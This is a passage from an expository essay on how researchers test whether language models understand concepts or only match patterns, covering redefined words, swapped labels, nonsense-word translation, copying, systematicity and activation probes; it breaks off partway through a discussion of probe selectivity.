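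The older models that confused the wug with the dax had trouble keeping track of definitions. But having more to remember may affect models less than people. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) asked small models to predict the output of short programs while holding an irrelevant key in memory, and the extra load made almost no difference.

Applying a rule repeatedly seems to be harder. When Thimmaiah and colleagues asked models for every step of a program's execution, only a few ever got the whole sequence right, and the best scored 35 percent. The measure is demanding because one mistake anywhere in a long program counts as a failure. Few people would say that a model that made one mistake in twenty steps hadn't understood the rules.

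### Suppressing a familiar meaning

One item in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, redefines π as 462 and asks the model to choose 4 or 3 as its first digit. The smallest model in every family tested did better than chance, but in over half the families the largest did not. The person who submitted the task had suspected that larger models would be more confident of the usual meaning and so less able to set it aside.

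The best current models have largely overcome the difficulty of suppressing a word's usual meaning. Wu and Xiao (2026) tested models on 1,244 of these items in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0 percent. Without the redefinition, both chose the usual meaning about 98 percent of the time, so it was still available to them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new meaning only 63.0 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some current models may therefore still fail on a redefined word because they have trouble suppressing its usual meaning.

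An older experiment separates suppressing a word's usual meaning from learning a new one. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models labelled examples of tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative. In one condition they swapped the two labels, and in another they replaced them with "foo" and "bar". Both conditions require the model to learn the labelling in context, from the examples, but only the swapped labels conflict with the words' normal meanings.

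Wei and colleagues scored the swapped condition against the true labels, so a model that followed the swap perfectly would get 0 percent. Text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, which means it mostly followed the swap. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50 percent; they had stopped giving the usual answers but had not adopted the new ones.

The most useful comparison is between Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM, the same model with extra training to follow instructions. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the smallest PaLM. With swapped labels, PaLM fell as low as 31 percent, but no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Instruction training made the models better at learning arbitrary labels but worse at overriding familiar ones. An experimenter who used only swapped labels might have wrongly concluded that Flan-PaLM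 was poor at learning from examples.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the swap with eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that the models could not override what labels mean. The main result is that the models never gave an answer that was both true and consistent with the swapped labels, but no model could have, because the swapped label is by definition not the true one.

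The models' rate of agreement with the swapped labels is more informative. After eight examples, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with them 52 to 53 percent of the time on two collections of film reviews, about what guessing would produce. Without any examples, it had labelled over 90 percent of the reviews correctly. Like GPT-3, it seems to have abandoned the old labelling without adopting the new one. Wei and colleagues gave their models 16 examples of each label, so some of these small models might also do better with more examples.

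### Examples that act as instructions

The way an experimenter asks a question can also make a test harder. Hu and Frank tested the same ability in two ways, for example by reading off the probability that a model gives to the last word of a passage and by asking the model which word is most likely to come next. Models did worse with the more demanding method, and the gap was larger for models that were smaller or had less training. A small model that fails a verbal question may therefore have more of the ability than it shows.

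(Asking directly sometimes works better, as White and Arase found with the chat version of Gemma 4 31B.)

Nonsense labels can have a particularly large side effect. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt gave eight labeled descriptions followed by an unlabeled one, such as an animal that barks and fetches sticks, for which the right answer is "dog". When all eight examples had the label "foo", the models gave "foo" over 92 percent probability and "dog" less than 0.2 percent. When the labels varied among five nonsense words, the models gave the five words a combined probability of 42 to 67 percent, and "dog" still less than 0.2 percent.

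The models could do the task well without any examples, so these answers don't show that they didn't know what barks. Real words had a similar effect. When all eight examples had the label "cat", accuracy on dogs fell to 12 percent or less in all six models. Replacing the last of the eight with a correctly labelled example raised accuracy from 0 to 100 percent, while making the same change to the first example had no effect. Liu also found that the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B almost always favoured the right answer, which later layers then overrode.

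Liu's argument that varied nonsense labels give a model no information, so its answer should return to "dog", isn't obviously right. A person who saw eight answers in a row drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb" might well expect the ninth to be one of them. The examples act as an instruction about which answers are allowed, and these models follow it very strictly, so the experiment provides little evidence about what they know of dogs. The effect was also much weaker in an instruction-trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters when Liu used its normal chat format.

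### People find altered problems harder too

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and language models the same logic problems, newly written so that nobody could have memorised them. The content of some problems supported the right answer, while the content of others conflicted with it. Neither group had much trouble with easy questions, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. When judging whether an argument was valid, both tended to accept it if the conclusion was believable, whether or not it followed from the premises.

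The hardest problems were versions of the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, but people often choose the 3 instead of the 7. People find the task much easier when the cards represent customers in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Several of the models also did better with realistic rules. In an earlier study that Lampinen and colleagues cite, even academic mathematicians got less than half of the abstract problems right.

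Mathematicians presumably understand "if", so a similar drop in a model's accuracy doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. One could instead conclude that people don't reason with purely abstract rules, which psychologists have debated for decades. Under either interpretation, the drop alone can't distinguish a model from a person.

Removing familiar content can even help. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a method that reduces each argument to its abstract structure before judging it, which substantially weakened the influence of believable conclusions. An experimenter who replaces "professors" with letters may therefore be making the task easier, because the believability of the conclusion can no longer bias the model's answer.

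Le and colleagues' study of code allows a more direct comparison, because it uses the same programs as an earlier experiment with 50 computer science students. Each program had versions that produced the same output but were harder to read. Some had uninformative variable names, and others had misleading ones. The hardest versions both renamed variables and rearranged the order of execution. The table shows the percentage of outputs that the students and the two best models predicted correctly.

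| | Original | Uninformative names | Misleading names | Renamed and rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 31.1 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 33.0 |

Between the original and the hardest version, the students lost 9 points, the DeepSeek model 8 and SmolLM3 12. If a drop of this size proved that a model didn't understand code, it would prove the same about the students. (The other five models never got more than 24 percent right on any version, so their scores say little about the effect of the changes.)

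Misleading names, however, lowered the two models' scores by 12 and 10 points compared with uninformative names, but lowered the students' scores by less than one point. Replacing helpful names with uninformative ones had hardly affected the models, so the drop seems to come from the false meanings. The most experienced students did best of all with misleading names, which Le and colleagues take as a sign that these students were following the structure of the code. That group was small, so its high score may be partly luck. Still, the comparison with students does count against the models when names are misleading, at least for models of this size.

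A human baseline is useful only if people and models are tested under the same conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses a grammar experiment in which people outperformed models, but the people had been given additional context. A human baseline also can't reveal work that only a model has to do, such as handling a name that is split into five tokens. The baseline must cover the same items, too. The people who tried the disguised language puzzles were given only a few of the easier ones, so we can't simply subtract their loss from the models' loss.

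### Did the model take in the change?

A comprehension check is a direct question about the altered definition or rule. For example, when Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in their number grids, they also asked the models where it was. GPT-4 located it in all nine positions and GPT-3.5 in only six. Both models' accuracy fell by the same amount on the altered grids, so failing to find the blank can't have been the main cause of the drop.

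Experimenters can also run checks on single items. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, a model answers 200 questions under the usual rule and then the same 200 under a changed rule. Before each question under the changed rule, the experimenter checks whether the model can state what the new rule implies for that item.

| Questions | Number | Right under the usual rule | Right under the changed rule |
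|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 180 (90%) | 138 (69%) |
| Model passed the check | 140 | 138 (99%) | 126 (90%) |
| Model failed the check | 60 | 42 (70%) | 12 (20%) |

The model's raw score falls from 90 percent under the usual rule to 69 percent under the changed one. If the experimenter excludes the questions on which the model failed the check, its score under the changed rule is 90 percent, the same as its overall score under the usual rule. The model then seems to reason equally well under either rule once it has understood the question.

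But this compares the full set of questions with an easier subset. The model had answered 99 percent of the 140 remaining questions correctly under the usual rule, so its accuracy on them fell by 9 points. An experimenter should therefore compare the same questions before and after the change. Even then, the result applies only to the easier questions.

Le and colleagues suspect that a similar selection affected one of their measurements. When the models solved programs correctly, they generally wrote more for harder versions but slightly less for the hardest version, probably because they could still solve only the simplest programs in that version.

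Excluding failed checks also assumes that understanding the new rule is separate from having the theory, which isn't always true. Somebody who can't take in that the bishops and knights have swapped places may have a poor grasp of how chess pieces move. An experimenter who discards every such failure could be discarding evidence that the theory is missing.

### Simpler problems about the same family

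A control problem keeps most of the original wording but is easier to solve. If a model can solve it, the shared wording can't explain why the model fails the original. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) applied this method to what they call the Alice in Wonderland problem. For example, Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister.

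GPT-4o got this right 59 percent of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51 percent and GPT-4 48 percent, and most other models of that generation did far worse. The better models could be right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. Changing a three to a four doesn't add strange strings, definitions or unusual instructions, so such additions can't explain this difference.

Nezhurina and colleagues then asked three easier questions about the same family:

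| Question | Answer | What a right answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | The number of brothers | Seeing that sisters share their brothers |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | Brothers + sisters | Choosing to add, and adding correctly |
| How many girls are there in total? | Sisters + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |

They chose the numbers so that each easier question had the same correct answers as the original, so a model that favoured certain numbers would have had the same trouble with both. Instead, models that had nearly always failed the original did well on the easier questions, and most of the fluctuation disappeared. Their failures on the original were evidently not due to trouble reading the sentences, doing the addition or knowing that Alice is a girl.

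The models might still have struggled to combine these steps, since each control question needs fewer of them. But that would not explain why the results changed so much with the numbers, because the steps are the same for every family. The failure is therefore stronger evidence that the models lack a general method than most of the failures on renamed problems are. Some responses did contain fully correct reasoning, so the larger models did have a method but used it unreliably.

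The models in this study date from 2025 or before. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59 percent on a version about friends instead of siblings, and its accuracy still depended heavily on the numbers in the problem. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less across versions and averaged over 70 percent. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these two had been trained on similar problems.

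### Looking at the wrong answers

A model's wrong answers can also help show why it failed. If it can't suppress a familiar meaning, its errors should mostly be the familiar answer, whereas if it has lost track of strange names, its errors should be more scattered. On a question with four options, a model that errs at random will pick the familiar answer in about a third of its errors. A model that picks it in 50 of 60 errors is clearly reverting to the familiar meaning. The redefinition items about π can't distinguish these causes because they have only two options, so every error is the familiar answer.

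Repeating a question also helps show whether an error is a random slip. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash about words with special local meanings but withheld the definitions. It got 44 percent of the questions wrong when the word was a redefined common word, compared with 25 percent when it was an invented one. In about 41 percent of its errors across the whole set, it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. Random slips would rarely be so consistent. But the familiar meaning of a redefined word was a reasonable guess, since the model had no way of knowing the local one.

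Other errors show that a model has found a different rule. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) reports that in 46 percent of GPT-4's mistakes on the analogies with a scrambled alphabet, the model had followed a less abstract rule that also fitted the example, compared with 39 percent of people's mistakes. It would be harsh to count such an answer simply as a failure of analogy, whether it came from GPT-4 or a person.

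Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) have since given these problems to newer models in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*. GPT-5.4 got 99.2 percent right when the pattern moved one letter at a time and 97.3 percent when it moved two. GLM-5.3's score fell from 58.7 percent on the one-letter problems to 29.5 percent on the two-letter problems. In the earlier research, people got 51.5 percent of the two-letter problems right.

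All six types of problem use the same scrambled alphabet, so they serve as controls for one another. On the two-letter problems, Qwen3.8-27B got only 3 percent right when it had to repair a sequence with one wrong letter, but it averaged about 75 percent on the other five types. The unfamiliar alphabet therefore can't fully explain the 3 percent score. Long and colleagues don't know what else explains it, and they report only whether each answer was right. Reading the wrong answers would be the obvious next step, since a model that restores the ordinary alphabet has a different problem from one that changes the wrong letter.

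## Does passing a controlled test show that the theory is present?

A model can also pass a controlled test without having the theory. The invented word "blenk" has no statistics of its own, but if a prompt says that a blenk is a mammal, the model can replace "blenk" with "mammal" and recall what people have written about mammals.

### Meaning borrowed from the definition

A program could replace each invented string with the category that the prompt gives for it, then answer according to which words usually accompany that category. If asked whether a blenk, defined as a mammal, feeds its young on milk, it would look up "mammal" and "milk" and answer yes. If the experimenter swapped the definitions, so that the blenk was a reptile and the drusp was the mammal, it would answer no. The program would therefore pass the swap test, which catches programs that only add up associations or use the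 nearest category, even though its only information about mammals is a table of word counts.

One remedy is a definition that contradicts what people usually write about the category. Suppose a blenk is a mammal with gills:

| How the answer is reached | Would a blenk drown if a net held it under water? | Does it feed its young on milk? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling text about mammals | Yes (wrong) | Yes |
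| Recalling text about fish | No | No (wrong) |
| Working out what gills would change | No | Yes |

A program that borrows its answers from any single familiar category will get one of the two questions wrong. But a cleverer program could get both right by matching each question to the closest word in the definition, using "gills" for the question about drowning and "mammal" for the question about milk.

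A question that combines two definitions is harder to answer in this way. For example, a tester could define a blenk as either a kind of rabbit or a kind of trout, vary what a drusp eats, and ask whether a drusp could eat a blenk.

| What a drusp eats | A blenk is a rabbit | A blenk is a trout |
|---|---|---|
| Only animals with fur | Yes | No |
| Any animal except those with fur | No | Yes |
| Only animals with scales | No | Yes |
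| Any animal except those with scales | Yes | No |

"Rabbit" and "fur" appear together in two of the eight prompts, and the right answer is yes in one and no in the other. The same is true of "rabbit" and "only", "fur" and "only", and every other such pair. Suppose a program gives "yes" a score by adding up contributions from single words and pairs of words. Its average score over the four prompts where "yes" is right will then be exactly the same as over the four where "no" is right, because every contribution appears equally often on both sides. (With conveniently chosen weights, such a program could still get seven of the eight prompts right, so it is better to compare the two averages than to count right answers.)

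A model that passes still relies on ordinary text for the fact that rabbits have fur, but no text about rabbits contains the answer.

The sentences about wugs and leafy vegetables, in which "although" reverses what "because" would imply, have a similar structure. Small open models performed at chance on the "although" sentences. Brubaker and colleagues found that the frequency of the connecting words in web text didn't explain the results. When they replaced the invented strings with real things, such as mangos, accuracy improved least on the "although" sentences, so knowledge of the real things apparently helps little when a model doesn't apply "although".

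Another approach is to leave out any category word whose associations the model could use. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, placed unrelated words such as "city" and "wing" on an invisible grid or line. For a grid, the prompt listed the words in the order that someone wandering at random from square to square would meet them. After enough steps, a reader can work out which words are neighbours. The prompt then gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word without help from anything people have written about cities.

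GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 had some success when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models got nearly everything right when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule from the examples but had trouble working out the layout and using it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, a model's success with "a blenk is a mammal" may be weak evidence of how well it handles a concept it has to build from the prompt alone.

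### What grammar gives away

Replacing every noun, verb and adjective in a passage with an invented string leaves the grammar in place, and the grammar conveys a lot about the meaning. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, gave language models passages altered in this way and asked for a translation into ordinary English. One passage began "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint". Gemini 2.5 Pro's translation correctly described federal law taking priority over state law in the United States, but it gave cigarettes as an example where the original gave medical devices.

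That passage came from a published paper, so Gemini might have seen the original in training. An ESPN article posted on the day of the test is better evidence. Gemini recovered that a player had made 88 receptions for 884 yards and that a team was offering him a one-year deal for $12 million, but it named the wrong teams. When OpenAI's o3 tried to reconstruct a recent Reddit post about whether a kind of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw, it produced a post about whether the flavouring MSG is safe to eat. After the experimenters restored only the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a post about Dutch smoked beef.

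The models could use the words the experimenters had left in, such as "the", "if", "any" and "with", along with numbers, punctuation and endings such as "-ed". Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas draw on the linguist Adele Goldberg's view that a language consists largely of constructions, patterns that carry some meaning of their own. A reader who sees only "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" can tell only that a male did something to some kind of thing. When the sentence appeared within a longer passage, though, models translated it as "He dragged a spare chair", and the original was "He dragged a second chair".

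A longer passage helps because each sentence can rule out some of the situations the passage might describe. Suppose a million situations fit one nonsense sentence, and each further sentence fits only a tenth of those that remain. After six more sentences, only one situation is left (1,000,000 × 0.1⁶ = 1). Real sentences overlap in what they rule out, so a reader would need more of them, but weak clues can together identify the subject even if none of them does so alone.

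Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, ran a larger experiment. They altered 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction and had GPT-5.1 translate them. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the translations averaged 0.59 when compared with the originals and 0.43 when compared with random passages of the same genre. On average, the model recovered much more than the genre but lost a good deal of the content, so the best translations are not typical.

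Memorisation explains some of the highest scores. The translation of a passage from *Great Expectations* scored 0.99, so GPT-5.1 must have recognised the book. But unpublished student essays averaged 0.61, compared with 0.69 for texts on the same topics that were in the training data. This difference wasn't statistically reliable, although a comparison of only nine pairs of texts could easily have missed a modest effect. Passages with a higher proportion of function words, such as pronouns and auxiliary verbs, were easier to translate, as expected if these words supplied the clues. Only models trained to reason in writing did the task well, and base models couldn't do it at all.

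This is a problem for any control that relies on invented strings. If an experimenter renames "put down" as "mib", a strong model might work out from the rules what "mib" stands for and then use the familiar associations that the renaming was meant to block. Gemini 3.1 Pro did something similar on a larger scale when it recognised Sokoban behind random names. Good performance after renaming therefore shows that a model doesn't need the original words in the prompt, but it may still be using them in its reasoning.

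Grammar can also lead a model to an answer that the question doesn't support. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give the example of a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?". A stored link between Paris and France could produce this answer on its own. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained OLMo 2 models on facts written in a different sentence pattern for each subject area. They then put the same facts into patterns from other areas.

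The largest of these models, with 13 billion parameters, got 94 percent right with the wording it had learned. It still got 93 percent right when key words were replaced with their opposites, which should have changed the meaning. Accuracy fell to 40 percent with a sentence pattern from another subject area. The pattern shouldn't have mattered this much if the model had relied only on stored pairs such as Paris and France. But random words in the familiar pattern reduced accuracy to 13 percent, so the pattern wasn't enough by itself.

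GPT-4o also did worse with unfamiliar patterns on a sentiment test, but Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know what was in its training data. They did not test reasoning models. An experimenter can reduce the risk by asking each question in several sentence patterns and using each pattern for questions with different answers.

### Copying from the prompt

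Some prompts contain the answer. Suppose the prompt is "A wug is a bird. Wugs lay eggs. A dax is a bird. Daxes", and the model continues with "lay eggs". It may have inferred this from what a bird is, or it may have copied the ending of the earlier sentence. Using made-up words doesn't rule out copying, because the two sentences have the same form.

Language models are very good at such copying. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) gave models a series of random tokens, then some unrelated tokens, then the start of the first series again. The model had to supply the next token. With series of ten tokens, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters was right 52 percent of the time, and one with 410 million was right 99 percent of the time. Random series like these don't occur in training text, so the models must have learned a general way of continuing a repeated pattern.

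Niu and colleagues also tested whether models could apply a template to new tokens. Each example showed four random tokens followed by a copy of one of them, always from the same position. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each position.

| Token to copy | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| Second | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Third | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Fourth | 90.1 | 99.1 |

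Random guessing among the four would be right 25 percent of the time, so Pythia hardly learned the template for the middle positions. A program that had learned the rule "copy the second token" would do as well with the second token as with the fourth.

Simple copying was also less accurate when the series contained rarer tokens. Niu and colleagues conclude that learning from the prompt goes beyond memorisation but falls short of running a symbolic algorithm, which would treat all tokens alike. The first half of this conclusion seems secure. The effect of rarity is harder to interpret. Training adjusts a rare token's internal vector less often, so the model may be worse at telling rare tokens apart, and even a fully general copying procedure would make mistakes if it confused two tokens. That wouldn't explain the trouble with middle positions, though.

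An experimenter can exclude copying by asking for an answer that isn't in the prompt. In another of Niu and colleagues' tasks, Canada and Germany hypothetically switch capitals. The prompt gives Berlin as Canada's new capital, and the model has to supply Germany's. The answer, "Ottawa", isn't in the prompt, and ordinary text almost never gives it as the capital of Germany.

### Do unlikely outputs refute the stochastic parrot?

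In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots". People have since used the phrase for several claims. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tries to refute a strong one, which is that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, can explain everything a model does. The study gave models descriptions of invented languages but no examples of the output. The rules were so odd that a correct answer would look very unlikely by the standards of ordinary text.

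It tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a base version of Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning, collecting 50 outputs from each for every rule. The first group of prompts addressed the worry about copying. One asked for an ordinary English story. A second made the same request but included a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. A third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table shows the median percentage of an output's letter pairs that came from the list.

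| Prompt | GPT-4o | OLMo 2 | Qwen3 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary story, with the list in the prompt | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Story in the new language | 56.6 | 70.7 | 62.9 |

Being told to use the list had a huge effect, far beyond the small effect of seeing it, so exposure alone can't explain the strange output. The models were still copying, in a sense, but mainly when the instructions called for it. Llama was an exception, using the listed pairs hardly more often in the new language than after merely seeing them.

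Another pair of rules required the models to add an irrelevant second verb to every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the instructions stressed that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model produced less similar pairs. Related verbs tend to occur near one another in ordinary writing, so the instruction went against a strong pattern.

The hardest rules involved translating between two invented languages. In one version, "-qw" marks the past in the first language and the future in the second, "-jx" changes from present to past, and "-kz" from future to present. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. Another version used mostly digits and punctuation marks, so the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. This version had about 17 rules to satisfy at once. Even with a 50% chance of satisfying each rule, a guess would satisfy all 17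 only about once in 131,000 attempts.

The study's most convincing result is that Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally produced exactly the right translation. Much of the other evidence on translation shows only that outputs were closer to the right answer than random strings were, and a jumble of the right symbols could achieve that too. The study also searched eight large training collections for 19 distinctive strings from the prompts and answers, and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts.

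On the version with digits and punctuation, the typical output's similarity to the right answer was 0.65 for Qwen3, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama. This steep decline suggests that the models depended heavily on familiar forms, as the study acknowledges. The study claims to prove only that models can sometimes follow an instruction's meaning against the surface statistics, and makes no claim about reasoning or human-like understanding.

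The evidence seems sufficient for this limited claim. Even one exact translation under rules that nobody had written down before is hard to attribute to which tokens usually occur together. But the strong claim is also easy to refute, and the results are consistent with a more cautious criticism, that models learn abstract patterns but apply them unreliably. Llama, the only base model, performed poorly, so it is also unclear how much of the ability comes from next-token prediction and how much from later training.

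### Passing one item and failing its neighbour

In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". They thought neural networks did not explain why these abilities go together.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni responded in 2023 with a small network trained on many tiny artificial languages. In each language, some invented words stand for coloured discs and others are instructions. If "fep" means a blue disc and "fep blicket" means three blue discs, then "blicket" means "three times". The network sees "kiki" only by itself, as a red disc, and has to work out that "kiki blicket" means three red discs. Lake and Baroni reported that their best network was perfectly systematic on their test.

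Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, gave this network the same examples but 100 new, randomly generated strings to interpret. They tried each string with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24, and never right on 25.

One of the strings the network failed on was only slightly different from a string in the original test. Written out in English, the original was "green surround green after green thrice", and the new string was "red surround green after green thrice". Green is the colour that the network has seen only by itself. The right output is three greens followed by red, green, red. The network produced this for 46 percent of the assignments. For another 24 percent, its output would be right if the words were grouped differently, which is an understandable mistake.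 For the remaining 30 percent, no grouping would make its output correct.

The network's accuracy also depended on details that should have been irrelevant. It got this string right 16 percent of the time when yellow was the new colour, compared with 62 percent for green. It had trained on instructions whose outputs were two to eight discs long, and it couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times. In a separate experiment, networks that had never trained on fourfold repetition couldn't reliably learn it, even though they had trained on shorter and longer repetitions.

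We can't infer from this network's failures how a current language model would do, because the network was small and trained for a single task. Goodale and Mascarenhas also didn't give the new strings to people, who might find some of them confusing. But in any test, a few hand-picked items can all fall within the part of the task that a system handles well. Here, five strings drawn at random would all have come from the 51 perfect ones only about 3 percent of the time (0.51⁵ ≈ 0.03).

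Random sampling also lets the experimenter calculate how strong the evidence from a perfect score is. A model that fails 5 percent of all possible items still has a 60 percent chance of passing ten random ones (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), but only about a 5 percent chance of passing 60. But the result applies only to the kind of item sampled, so a hundred correct solutions with two to eight discs would not show whether the model can solve the puzzle with nine.

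Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that even a perfect score can leave the connections between sentences unexplained. In a language with just four sentences, "Ann saw Ann", "Ann saw Bill", "Bill saw Ann" and "Bill saw Bill", a system could store all four as a list and never make a mistake, but the list wouldn't explain why anyone who knows one of them knows the others. With 1,000 names there would be a million sentences, so a list would be implausible. A broad enough test can therefore make a list very unlikely, but it can't provide the explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted.

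### Pattern matching as a part of intelligence

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe pattern matching as a key ingredient of intelligence and argue that human thought relies on it too, so they would reject the choice between matching patterns and really thinking. For example, nearly all the adults they have tested can say what makes a number even, but people sometimes mistake a number like 798 for an odd one. They think people manage rigorous logic and mathematics largely with the help of tools such as notation, diagrams and language.

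Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, a reply, objects that a model doesn't need to think to do a task such as diagnosing a patient. The model can produce text loosely associated with the symptoms, and it can do homework by statistically filling in blanks.

The two sides disagree mostly about what to call the models' behavior, and less about what the models do. "Filling in blanks" is a fair description of the test with federal law, especially since Gemini 3 Pro could recover the gist even when every nonsense word was replaced with the word BLANK, but filling them in correctly required knowledge of how federal and state law are related. The claim that a model is "only matching patterns" isn't specific enough to test, because different patterns can predict different answers. For some questions about a mammal with gills, a pattern that links "mammal" to "milk" predicts a wrong answer,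 while one that links gills to breathing, and breathing to drowning, predicts the right one. The second pattern begins to look like a small piece of a theory.

### What a pass rules out

A pass counts against the explanations that predicted a failure, but the others remain possible. Suppose an experimenter starts with three explanations of how a model answers questions about blenks. The first two columns of probabilities below are invented, and the rest follow from Bayes' rule.

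| Explanation | Before any test | Chance of passing the swap test | After passing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a theory of animals | 30% | 90% | 48% |
| It substitutes "mammal" and recalls text | 30% | 90% | 48% |
| It uses the nearest category | 40% | 5% | 4% |

Passing the test almost rules out the nearest-category explanation. It raises the probability of a theory and of substitution by the same amount, because both predicted a pass.

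The experimenter next asks the model about a mammal with gills. If the model would pass 80 percent of the time with a theory and 20 percent with either of the other methods, a pass raises the probability of a theory to 79 percent and lowers that of substitution to 20 percent. These figures hold only if the list of explanations is complete. If the model could also pass by matching each question to the closest word in the definition, that explanation belongs in the table too, and the experimenter needs a further test, such as the one with the rabbit and the trout, to distinguish it from a theory.

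## Can looking inside the model settle the question?

A model that infers what a blenk is can give the same answers as one that just replaces "blenk" with "mammal", but the two should compute those answers differently. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called an activation. Anyone who has the model's weights can record and change these numbers.

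Looking inside the model allows two further tests. If a model uses something like HIPE's causal graph for mops, some part of its activations should differ between stories about absorbent and unabsorbent mops. If a researcher changes that part while the model runs, the answer should change as the graph predicts. Switching the activations for the mop's material from absorbent to unabsorbent should turn "yes, it wiped up the spill" into "no", while switching those for the mop's history should have very little effect.

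### Reading a variable with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from activations. To build one for absorbency, a researcher would:

1. Write many stories and label each one "absorbent" or "unabsorbent".
2. Run the model on every story and record the activation of one token at one layer.
3. Train the probe on some of these recordings.
4. Test it on the rest.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

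P(absorbent) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the activation, and training determines the values of *w* and *b*. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose *h* had only two, 0.8 and −0.2. If the weights in *w* were 2 and 1 and *b* were −0.5, the total would be 0.9 and the probability would be 0.71.

One experiment used a probe to test whether the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B kept track of events on an imaginary login page. Three failed attempts lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count of failures. The records of these events never stated whether the user was logged in, locked out or in one of four other states. The probe identified the right state 88.6 percent of the time, but a classifier given only the text of the records, without the model's activations, was right 76.9 percent of the time.

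The order of events is a better test, because logging in and then out leaves a user in a different state from logging out and then in. In cases where only the order determined the state, a method that ignored order could be right at most 60.4 percent of the time, but the probe was right 80.8 percent of the time. The model's activations must therefore have contained information about the order.

They did not seem to contain a count of three. When the choice was between "two failures" and "locked" in these cases, the probe was right 50.8 percent of the time, about the same as tossing a coin, and no layer was meaningfully better. Stating the rules at the start of the record raised this only to 56 percent. (A linear probe could miss a count that the model stored in a more complicated form.)

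When a probe is wrong, the model may have stored the wrong state, or it may have stored no state, leaving the probe to guess. To find out which, the experimenter trained two new probes on separate halves of the data. If the model had stored a definite but wrong count, both probes should have found it. They agreed on only 34 percent of the cases the original probe had got wrong, so those errors were probably guesses, even though the original probe had been 79 to 93 percent confident in them.

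### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can also score well by learning the task from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with random labels. Their probes read activations from ELMo, an early language model, and sorted words into 45 parts of speech. In the control task, they assigned each word one of the 45 labels at random and used the same label in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

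They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

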